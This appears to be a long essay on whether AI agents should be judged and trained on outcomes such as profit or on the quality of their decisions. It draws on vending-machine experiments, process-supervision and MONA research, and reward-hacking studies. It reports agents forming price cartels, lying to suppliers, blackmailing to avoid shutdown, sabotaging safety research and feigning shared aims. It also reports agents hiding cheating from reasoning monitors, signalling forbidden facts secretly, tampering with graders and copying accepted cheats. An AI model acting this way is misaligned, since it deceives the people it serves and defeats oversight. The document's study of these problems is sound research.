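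The improved shop still had odd weaknesses. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive were keen until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

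By the end of 2025, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit, according to PaPoo's *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (2026). In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and both businesses were still losing money in September. Both have to pay high rents and human staff, so a good human manager might have lost money there too.

### How long does it take to recognise a good manager?

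Profit depends on rent, weather, rivals and luck as well as the manager's skill. Even when each decision is either right or wrong, it takes a long record of decisions to detect a small difference in skill.

Suppose one manager is right 52% of the time and another 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The number of decisions needed from each manager to tell them apart is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

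where p₁ and p₂ are the managers' success rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 means that two equally good managers would look different only 5% of the time (a two-sided test). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The calculation is then

n = 2.80² × (0.2496 + 0.25) / 0.02² = 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

A manager who makes one such decision every working day would need about 39 years to make 9,800.

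If each decision wins or loses $1,000, the better manager earns an average of $10,000 more than the coin-tosser over a year of 250 decisions. But luck typically moves each manager's yearly total by about $16,000, so the coin-tosser will earn more in roughly one year out of three, and an owner who promotes whoever made more money that year will promote the wrong person just as often.

Bigger differences in skill take far fewer decisions to detect. About 385 decisions each are enough to distinguish a manager who is right 60% of the time from the coin-tosser. An AI agent can also build up a record far faster than a person. If it sets 1,000 prices a day, it reaches 9,800 decisions within ten days, and a developer can run many copies at once. Critics can fairly say that this makes profit a better guide to an AI's skill than to a chief executive's. But the formula assumes that luck affects each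 decision independently. A heatwave raises the sales of every drink in every machine in the city, so the developer learns much less from 1,000 prices set during the same heatwave than from 1,000 set in unrelated conditions.

Simulated results are noisy too. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs, with a margin of $2,094, and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937, with a margin of $1,181. The $245 gap is far too small to show which model runs a business better, even though each run covered a simulated year.

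Profit can also favour an agent that hardly tries. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The 15 businesses it lists had together made 12 sales and lost $2,742. One of the Claude businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. An OpenAI model's business, Exhibit Volume, had sold nothing but was ahead on profit because it had lost only $18. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15. Most new businesses spend money before they earn any, so you can't tell from an early loss whether the money was invested sensibly or wasted.

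### Judging the decision when the manager makes it

A reviewer can judge each of the AI's decisions on the information available at the time rather than on its results, much as Delaware's courts do with company directors under the business judgment rule. If a vending agent ordered stock for a festival, the reviewer could ask whether it compared several suppliers, based its order on past sales and the weather forecast, and kept enough cash for a bad month. The answers to these questions would be the same even if it rained and the stock didn't sell.

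These questions aren't enough on their own, because an agent can reason well from the information available and still form a price cartel. It may correctly predict that the cartel will be profitable because its rivals will cooperate and nobody will investigate. The standard therefore has to include law and honesty, as it does for a human manager. The reviewer should mark down the invented soda price even if the new supplier would have agreed to $1.00 anyway, and the cartel even if it collapsed within a day and earned nothing.

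Reviewing an agent's decisions takes a lot of reading. A run of Vending-Bench produces between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, far more than an owner would read, so another AI would probably have to do most of it. The reviewer also has to know the business. Refusing $100 for $15 worth of drinks is clearly a mistake, but it's much harder to say whether a supermarket should charge 4% less for bread to bring in shoppers who also buy wine. The supermarket can find out by trying the lower price in some branches and comparing their sales with the rest. If the reviewer uses the results to revise the pricing standard, the company learns from outcomes without scoring the agent on the profit that followed one decision.

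Critics reply that an owner will replace even a prudent manager if the business keeps losing money, and has no obligation to judge an AI fairly. A shop that can't pay its rent will close long before anyone has studied 9,800 decisions.

This is true, but the owner may be making any of three decisions. One owner may close the San Francisco shop because no manager could cover the rent, which isn't a judgment of the manager. Another may take three years of losses as a sign that the manager's decisions weren't as good as they seemed. This owner is still trying to judge performance, and the inference is sensible if comparable shops made money. A third may replace the manager just to see whether somebody else has better luck. Only the third owner judges the manager purely by the outcome and, by the arithmetic above, will often replace a good one.

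The reply is strongest against a standard of prudence that ignores profit. A manager who prepares careful forecasts and keeps every promise but never finds anything customers will pay for lacks part of the skill of management, not just luck. A reviewer who left that part out would be using the wrong standard. An owner can therefore insist on a manager who is good at making money and still refuse to count money made by lying.

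### Does cheating for profit mean seeking power?

Lying to a supplier about the price of soda is misconduct in pursuit of a target. Convergent incentives are broader because they give an agent a reason to seek power whatever its target is. An agent could try to take over its company without lying, and one that cheats customers out of refunds might only want a good year-end balance. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, lists power-seeking, deception and reward hacking as separate behaviors to watch for.

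According to PaPoo, Andon Labs built its first vending test because it worried that AI might acquire resources by itself in the real world. But the agent is instructed to make money, so a high balance shows that a model can acquire resources when told to, but not whether it would do so unasked. An agent that can only trade, send emails and take notes also has few chances to escape supervision, so if it doesn't escape, that is weak evidence that it wouldn't given more chances.

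In the Arena games, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and planned to make a rival dependent on it, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Influence over a rival is a kind of power, but here it was also a way to make money. Agents in the Arena also have a survival motive, because the prompt threatens less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic. An agent that puts pressure on its rivals under that threat may be seeking profit, survival or control, and its behavior in the game isn't enough to tell which.

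A more informative test would give the agent a chance to gain control that wouldn't increase its balance. For example, an agent that had already met its profit target might find the password to its supervisor's account. An agent that used the password to cancel the next inspection would look much more like it was seeking power than one that invented a price for soda.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall more direct tests of self-protection from the previous year, in which models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Their new cases include agents that sabotaged code and helped with fraud. A developer could test whether scoring an agent on profit makes it more inclined to seek power by training one copy of a model on profit and another on the quality of its business decisions, then giving both the blackmail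 test.

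## Can agents be trained without rewarding results, and what does it cost?

To train an agent on the quality of its business decisions rather than on profit, a developer needs a person or another model to rate what the agent did. Researchers have compared these ratings with outcome rewards since at least 2022, mostly on mathematics and small artificial tasks.

### Where the scores come from

An outcome reward from an automatic check is the easiest kind of score to produce. A program runs the agent's code against tests, or compares its answer with an answer key, and returns a 1 or a 0. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, such checks suit rigorous subjects like mathematics and coding.

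When no program can check the work, a person or a model can grade it against a rubric that covers the product, how the agent produced it, or both. For example, a rubric for a market report might require a source for every figure, which the grader can check by reading the report. It might also require the agent to look for a second source before relying on the first, which the grader can check only from a record of the work. Under process supervision, the grader scores each step separately, such as each line of a proof.

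In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding only final answers with rewarding reasoning steps. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers and needed less human labelling, but more of those right answers rested on faulty reasoning. Using step labels, or a learned judge that gave similar feedback, the researchers cut the share of correct solutions with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

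A year later, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), based on 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one judge on the step labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The step-trained judge picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the other judge did so for 72.4%. Lightman's team concluded that the safer method was also the more capable one, at least in mathematics. However, they used the judges only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Anthropic was also hopeful, and wrote in 2023 that process-oriented learning might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability.

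Developers then found that outcome rewards worked very well. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) traces the change to OpenAI's o1, which learned to plan through large-scale reinforcement learning, and to DeepSeek's R1, for which rewards based on final results were enough. Agents trained this way learn by trial and error, so they don't need people to write out examples of the work. People can label a photograph in seconds, but writing out every search, dead end and revision behind a good research report is so expensive that few developers could collect enough examples.

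For open-ended work, developers still need some other kind of score. Moonshot AI reports that it trained its Kimi K2.5 model partly with AI graders that assess qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. Sang and colleagues consider rewards for research reports an unsolved problem, because readers value insight and critical analysis, which are matters of opinion. They also warn that an agent rewarded only for its final result on the open web may learn to rely on false patterns that happened to produce the right answer.

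### One score for many steps

Many developers now use a version of policy gradient called GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an "advantage":

A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure about −0.58. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, including any that wasted time.

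*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses information about steps to share out this credit more sensibly. It multiplies each action's advantage by a weight, and the weights within an attempt must average 1. For example, if a successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and its four actions have weights of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, the best action gets 2.08 and the worst gets 1.38. The weights are always positive, so the outcome still decides whether an attempt gets credit or blame. Across three sets of tasks and three small models, this method did 10.6% better than GRPO on average.

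In the same experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters succeeded at simulated household tasks 28.1% of the time after training on step signals alone, 74.2% after training on outcomes, and 86.3% with Yang's combination. But the step signal measured how much a hint changed the model's own choices. A supervisor who understood the task would have given a better signal, so the comparison is little evidence of how well process supervision can work at its best.

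### When step scores and outcomes conflict

Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program, and a supervisor scores each step for the progress it makes. The agent can start in either of two ways:

| Opening step | Score for that step | Best total score afterwards | Sum | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the error log | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Reproduce the fault | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 90% |

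If training adds up the scores of all the steps, the agent learns to reproduce the fault, which also gives the best chance of a repair. It learns to read the log instead if each step is credited only with its own score.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the general rule. Let h be everything that has happened so far. Let A_S(h) be the set of next actions that lead to the highest expected total of step scores, and A_out(h) the set that leads to the best expected final outcome. An agent that does as well as possible on step scores is certain to do as well as possible on the outcome if and only if

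A_S(h) ⊆ A_out(h) for every h

Any action that is best for the step scores must also be best for the outcome. This rule covers only the best actions, so the step scores can rank the rest in any order.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a guessing task in which an agent could pay for evidence from tools of varying reliability before it answered. Agents trained on the outcome behaved most like the optimal planner, while those trained on immediate progress behaved most like a short-sighted rule that always picks the tool that helps most at that step. The researchers then gave each action partial credit for progress at later steps. With 50% credit, the agents still mostly followed the short-sighted rule, but with 70% they mostly followed the optimal planner. At 95%, the step scores and the outcome no longer conflicted in any of the test cases. However, the tasks were small and tidy, and their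 hand-written scoring rules made less messy mistakes than real supervisors do.

A developer with a perfect measure of the outcome would want the condition to hold. If the measure is flawed, an agent may score highest by exploiting the flaw, and step scores that meet the condition would favour doing so. The café owner in the previous section wants an honest adviser, so the step scores must conflict with profit whenever lying to the supplier would raise it. Some of the lost profit is therefore due to honesty, and the developer has no reason to try to recover it. The short-sighted agents, by contrast, lost something the developer did want because they planned badly.

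### Can outcomes train the supervisor?

Scoring steps well requires a good judge, and the human labels used to train one are expensive. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained judges without any step labels. The judge reads a solution it didn't write, reasons about it, marks each step as sound or unsound, and predicts whether the final result is right. Only that prediction earns a reward. Checking the steps helps the judge predict the result, so the training should also improve its checking.

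A small model's score for finding the first faulty step in a mathematics solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on about 3,200 solutions. On agent tasks such as web research and customer service, a similar model's score rose only from 43.7 to 49.1. The two tests use different measures, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.

Fan and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality:

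I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is how much the judge's written reasoning, Z, reveals about which steps are sound, Y, beyond what the judge's initial impression, R, already does. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the final result, D, given only that impression. H_b(P_e) depends on how often the judge still gets the result wrong after reasoning. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the result that would remain if the judge also knew exactly which steps were sound.

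Suppose the result starts out as uncertain as a coin toss, or 1 bit, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which leaves up to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. In a proof, knowing that every step is sound nearly settles the result, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. An agent doing web research can take only sensible steps and still fail because it never opened the page it needed. If that kind of failure leaves half a bit of uncertainty, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

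Much of the work that companies want from AI is closer to web research than to proofs, so developers can't assume that this method will give them good supervisors. Even a judge that learned well from outcomes could pick up bad standards from them. A judge that learned from sales figures, for example, might come to approve of misleading emails because they can increase sales. This problem doesn't arise in mathematics, where the outcome is a correct answer that nobody can reach by misleading a customer.

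### Scoring each step with foresight

As described earlier, Byrnes objected that an agent trained with foresight approval might never achieve anything significant. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested a version of the idea on language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines "myopic optimization", in which training credits each action only with its own score, with "non-myopic approval", in which the score reflects where an overseer thinks the action is likely to lead.

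Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in situation s_i that maximises the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards:

r(s_i, a) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j) ], summed over every later step j

The discount γ can make distant rewards count for less. Purely myopic training drops the sum and maximises r(s_i, a) alone. MONA puts foresight back in a different form:

r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a)

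Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing what the action led to. In the repair example, an experienced engineer would score reproducing the fault above reading the log, because they know what reproducing a fault makes possible. The agent can therefore learn long plans, provided the overseer can see the point of each step.

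In the main experiment, an AI model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides. A thorough set of tests includes triangles for which the answer is no. A trivial set contains only triangles for which the answer is yes, so a program that always answers yes will pass. With invented scores, the choice looks like this:

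| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA credits the test-writing step only with its own 0.9, so the agent has no reason to prefer trivial tests, even if the grader doesn't notice that they are a trick.

The models behaved as this reasoning predicts. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same answer. Its training score was high, but its code did badly on good tests that it never saw. Both agents learned from the same graders, but the MONA agent had a lower training score and wrote better code. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve.

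Farquhar and colleagues also prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and every later reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the immediate situation and the scores for the current action. They define an agent as having an incentive to control something if its action can change its reward by affecting that thing.

This matters for convergent incentives. An agent trying to supply a town with clean water benefits from controlling the budget because it can use the money later. Under MONA, the agent receives reward for taking control of the budget only if the overseer approves of that step in itself.

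The theorem covers only incentives that come from this training. A model may have picked up other aims earlier, and MONA doesn't remove them. The agent can also still gain by misleading the overseer about a single action or flattering a user in a single reply. In the coding experiment, it could have written code in one step that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend using MONA with other safeguards and keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

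### What the overseer can't foresee

In a second experiment, the agent summarised each loan application and then made a decision from the summary. It was supposed to ignore one fact about the applicant, but the researchers had arranged the data so that using this fact raised the score. Ordinary training taught the agent to pass the fact along secretly through the wording of the summary, whereas MONA didn't.

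The researchers then changed the approval score to the quality of the decision that a frozen copy of the model reached when it finished the task from each summary. The secret signalling came back. The agent still earned credit for only one step at a time, but the score for that step now depended on results.

More sophisticated overseers can end up rewarding results by accident. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer that asks a prediction market to judge each summary. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a good score, and the overseer would reward the signal without knowing it was there. To avoid this, the overseer has to ask whether the action is a sensible way to do the job.

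This restriction rules out any good strategy that no overseer can recognise in advance. In 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, top players thought it was a blunder and understood only later that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have marked it down. Go has a perfect measure of success, so ruling out move 37 would have sacrificed a good move for no benefit. In business, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may only look good because it exploits a flaw in the measure.

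But the method lets an agent do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly reflects how well a given expert would do from each new position, the agent will do at least as well as that expert. A chess player who could ask a grandmaster to evaluate the position after every possible move, and always chose the best, would play at least as well as the grandmaster. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the agent would find the best possible strategy. So Byrnes's "potentially infinite" loss depends on how much worse people are at evaluating a good step than the agent is at finding one.

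Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still catch and fix most reward hacking, and that the harm from missing some was limited. Since then, no large developer appears to have announced that it trains commercial agents with MONA.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a later test on a small grid puzzle from the original work. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time.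 It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so lack of practice may explain much of the failure. Measuring how much foresight approval reduces performance on commercial work would still require an experiment on commercial work.

### Does cheating on tests damage character?

Reward hacking can be more than a quality problem. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that models that learn to trick their tests can go on to misbehave in worse ways. Jose and Stastny (2026) write in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims, although nobody had rewarded them for any of this.

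Anthropic reduced the spread by preventing the cheating, or by adding varied safety training. The most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in one sentence of its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it behaved much better elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be a rule-breaker, while one that has permission learns only a way to pass tests.

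Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so only cheating earned a reward. They then checked, among other things, whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that had learned to cheat without permission did worse on these checks, while models with permission to cheat scored about the same as models that never cheated.

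They also tried to change the model's opinion in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model praised reward hacking and defended it in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. So a model can express a belief that doesn't control what it learns from later training, and training it on descriptions of a practice's standards may not instil them.

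Other attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained several open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misconduct varied a lot. In four runs that began with documents about the tricks, the rate of framing a colleague ranged from 15% to 65%, while most other measures stayed low. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting gave Golechha and colleagues no measurable benefit. Two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, have also learned to cheat on varied coding tasks while showing almost no wider misconduct.

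These experiments only partly support the practice-based proposals. Rewarding a model for cheating can seriously harm its character. But in Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained on the same kind of outcome reward with the loopholes closed didn't deteriorate in this way. The critics can therefore answer that developers should keep outcome rewards and write better tests.

That answer depends on finding the loopholes. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour. Missing a few such tasks may be enough to teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with the ability to tamper with the program that checked the answers. Models learned to cheat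 even when only 1% of the worked examples they first imitated contained cheating, and later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Developers also can't be sure that a remedy has worked just because a model behaves well in the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can leave behind bad behaviour that appears only when some cue in the context triggers it.

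### Learning to please the grader

Even an agent that never cheats may learn to do whatever it thinks its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it thinks graders like, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the developer's.

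The o3 model increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. The researchers then planted the belief that graders reward honesty, or that they reward finishing the task. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether a version from late in training kept the promise depended heavily on which belief it held, while the belief made little difference to a version from early in training.

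This suggests that long training on rewards can turn honesty into a way of earning reward, which is what critics of outcome rewards fear. But replacing the outcome with a supervisor's rating wouldn't obviously help, because an agent can learn to chase ratings too. Grietzer's scheme, which trains on ratings of quality, has the same weakness, since it needs an agent that keeps acting well in new situations, including those where it believes nobody is rating it.

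### The trouble with scoring reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers can score that text to judge performance, but doing so can train a model to hide its cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which they used one model to read the reasoning of another that was cheating on coding tasks, and penalised the second model for thoughts about cheating. With enough of this training, the second model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the developers lost their best way of catching it.

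Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since the misbehaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. Their loan experiment isn't an example of this, because when the researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, the agent hid the forbidden fact just as before.

A model's reasoning can be misleading even when training doesn't score it. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model worked towards an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheated in its answer. This happened more often when training strongly penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

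Some statements in a model's reasoning are safer to score because a computer can check them. In chess, a program can test a model's claim about who is winning, and a false claim will fail the test however well it is written. A developer can also score what the agent did, such as which files it opened and what it told a supplier, and leave its private reasoning unscored so that auditors can still learn from that reasoning.

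But actions alone don't always show how well an agent behaved. Andon Labs needed a model's working memory or reasoning to tell whether a false price in a Vending-Bench email was a lie. A score based only on the email would treat an honest mistake and a deliberate lie alike. To punish the lie more, the developer would have to use the reasoning, which would give the model a reason to stop writing down that it is lying.

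## Does competition bring outcome judging back?

A developer could train a sales agent by scoring every act on honesty and skill, ignoring its sales, and still withdraw it because a rival's agent sells more. Critics can still make this point if they lose the argument about training. Developers keep the models that sell, buyers keep the agents that get results, and professions drop standards that keep failing. If agents and standards survive because of their results, the surviving agents may behave much as if developers had rewarded results from the start.

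### What markets select for

The economist Armen Alchian compared competition between firms to natural selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Only profitable firms survive, whatever their owners were trying to do. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, although none of them chose it for the petrol. In the same way, honest agents that lose money won't stay on the market, however good their developer's intentions are.

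A firm passes Alchian's test if it makes some profit, even if a larger one was possible. He points out that the fastest runner wins a race even if all the competitors loaf. An honest agent therefore has to cover its costs against its actual rivals, but it doesn't have to match the most profitable agent anyone could build.

Survival is also poor evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and a dozen or so would last a thousand years if heirs took over. Alchian says that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful. This is discouraging for a careful agent, but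 it also means that buyers who copy the survivors may be copying methods that succeeded only by luck.

Alchian says firms copy successful ones because they can't work out the best action for themselves. He thinks many business conventions, such as the usual mark-up or the "proper" advertising policy, are imitations of past successes. So results can shape a trade's standards even when each worker follows those standards only because that is how the job is done. If price-fixing had made the leading traders rich, newcomers might learn it as good practice.

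### Practices and the companies that house them

MacIntyre has a similar worry about practices and the institutions that pay for them. He thinks honesty, justice and courage often stop people from becoming rich, famous or powerful. In a society that mainly pursued wealth, fame and power, he would expect the virtues to decline, perhaps almost completely, while imitations of them became common. The same could happen in a market for AI agents if buyers rewarded agents for sounding scrupulous and seldom checked what they did.

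MacIntyre relies on a practice's members to resist the institution, as a surgeon might refuse an order to rush operations. This defence works poorly for AI, because the developer is the institution and an AI that resisted retraining would be doing what safety researchers most want to prevent. Most of the resistance would have to come from people, such as the developer's staff, its customers or an outside body. MacIntyre's account allows for this. He says that building and sustaining an institution has all the characteristics of a practice, so the managers of an AI company could have their own standards to uphold.

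Moore (2002), in *On the implications of the practice–institution distinction*, disagrees with some business scholars about whether a virtuous firm can survive in a competitive market. He quotes one of them, Dobson, as writing that such a firm "would rapidly perish". Moore argues that a retailer that thinks only about profit will neglect the skills of retailing and eventually lose the ability to run shops. He also sees a use for managers who watch the figures, because practitioners can become self-satisfied and may be the last to notice that their work has got worse.

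Moore expects excellence to bring in enough for a firm to survive in the long run, which is all that Alchian's test requires. He doesn't promise that it will raise profits. His evidence is weak. He cites a survey of research that suggests companies with better social and ethical records also do better financially, but this may be because profitable companies find it easier to behave well.

### Two attractors

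In 2022 Ought described a race between two ways of building AI. Each might be an "attractor", a state that systems tend to move towards and then stay in. One is end-to-end optimisation, where builders adjust every part of a system to raise a single overall score. This can nearly always improve the score, so builders are always tempted to do it.

The other attractor is a system that protects its own standards. Suppose one part of an AI business adviser proposes changing some internal settings only because profits rise when it does. A second part reviews every proposal and the reasoning behind it. It rejects this one because, after the change, nobody could say what the adjusted part was for.

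Ought admits that the second attractor looks much narrower than the first. The reviewer protects only its own system, so a competitor can still optimise everything. The reviewer also needs a fairly clear line between parts with an understandable job and parts without one. End-to-end optimisation also has the stronger record, having replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Ought thought process-based systems were still ahead in 2022, mainly because most software used little machine learning. The success of outcome rewards since then has probably narrowed that lead or reversed it. But Ought expected things to go reasonably well if most systems were largely process-based, with a little outcome optimisation, by the time AI transformed the economy.

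Grietzer, in The Gradient, argues that practices should withstand selection better than goals. When an excellent act creates the conditions for more excellent acts, its success strengthens the habit that produced it. An agent with a goal has to worry that whatever it sets up to reach that goal will start to pursue other aims. His example is a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and raises its budget whenever it convincingly reports an agitator. The police may grow until they distort the government's whole effort. A government committed to promoting democracy democratically applies the same standard to the police as to itself, so the police can't promote democracy by undemocratic means.

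This is persuasive about one agent or organisation, but less so about competition between them. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves. And the benefits of excellent work often go to everyone. A good proof helps all mathematicians, and an honest seller makes customers more willing to trust all sellers, including the liars. If honest work raises everybody's earnings by a tenth, the liars keep their whole advantage. Selection favours excellence only if enough of the benefit comes back to whoever did the excellent work.

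### When does cutting corners pay?

A small model, with invented figures, shows how much this matters. Suppose 5% of the agents in a market cut corners. Each corner-cutter earns 130 in a round and each honest agent earns 100, and each group grows in proportion to its earnings. If r is a corner-cutter's earnings divided by an honest agent's, the corner-cutters' share after n rounds is

0.05 rⁿ / (0.05 rⁿ + 0.95)

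Without penalties, r is 1.3. If penalties take a quarter of the corner-cutters' earnings, they keep 97.5, and r falls to 0.975.

| Round | Corner-cutters' share, no penalties | Corner-cutters' share, with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 13% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 30% | 4.1% |
| 11 | 49% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 55% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 91% | 3.1% |

Without penalties, corner-cutters' market share passes 50% in the twelfth round, even though no developer rewards agents for cutting corners. Penalties make that share shrink, but it takes 29 rounds to halve. Their share stops growing when the penalty reaches 30 of the 130 they earn, or about 23%.

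The 30 is an average over all corner-cutters, so if inspectors catch only one in ten each round, the fine must be more than 300, which is over twice what a corner-cutter earns. A business with a single agent might be unable to pay that, but a developer running ten corner-cutters takes in 1,300 and can. A fine of 300 would leave the developer with exactly what ten honest agents would have earned. Fines are therefore more likely to work if they fall on a large developer than on a small firm that rents one agent.

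The model leaves out a lot. Customers may learn to avoid corner-cutters, which would lower their earnings below 130, or honest agents may get better at their work. Corner-cutters may also use their extra earnings to cut prices. If each agent costs 90 a round to run and a price war lowers all earnings by 15%, honest agents earn 85 and go out of business. Unpunished corner-cutters still earn about 110, so only they pass Alchian's modest test of making some profit.

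### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also copy misconduct when neither a market nor further training favours it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

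Most of the experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code from the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the tests. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

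Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat out of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance label as permission to cheat, and that they also learn how to cheat from the record, because it shows them the only kind of code that passes.

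Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record already listed it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two.

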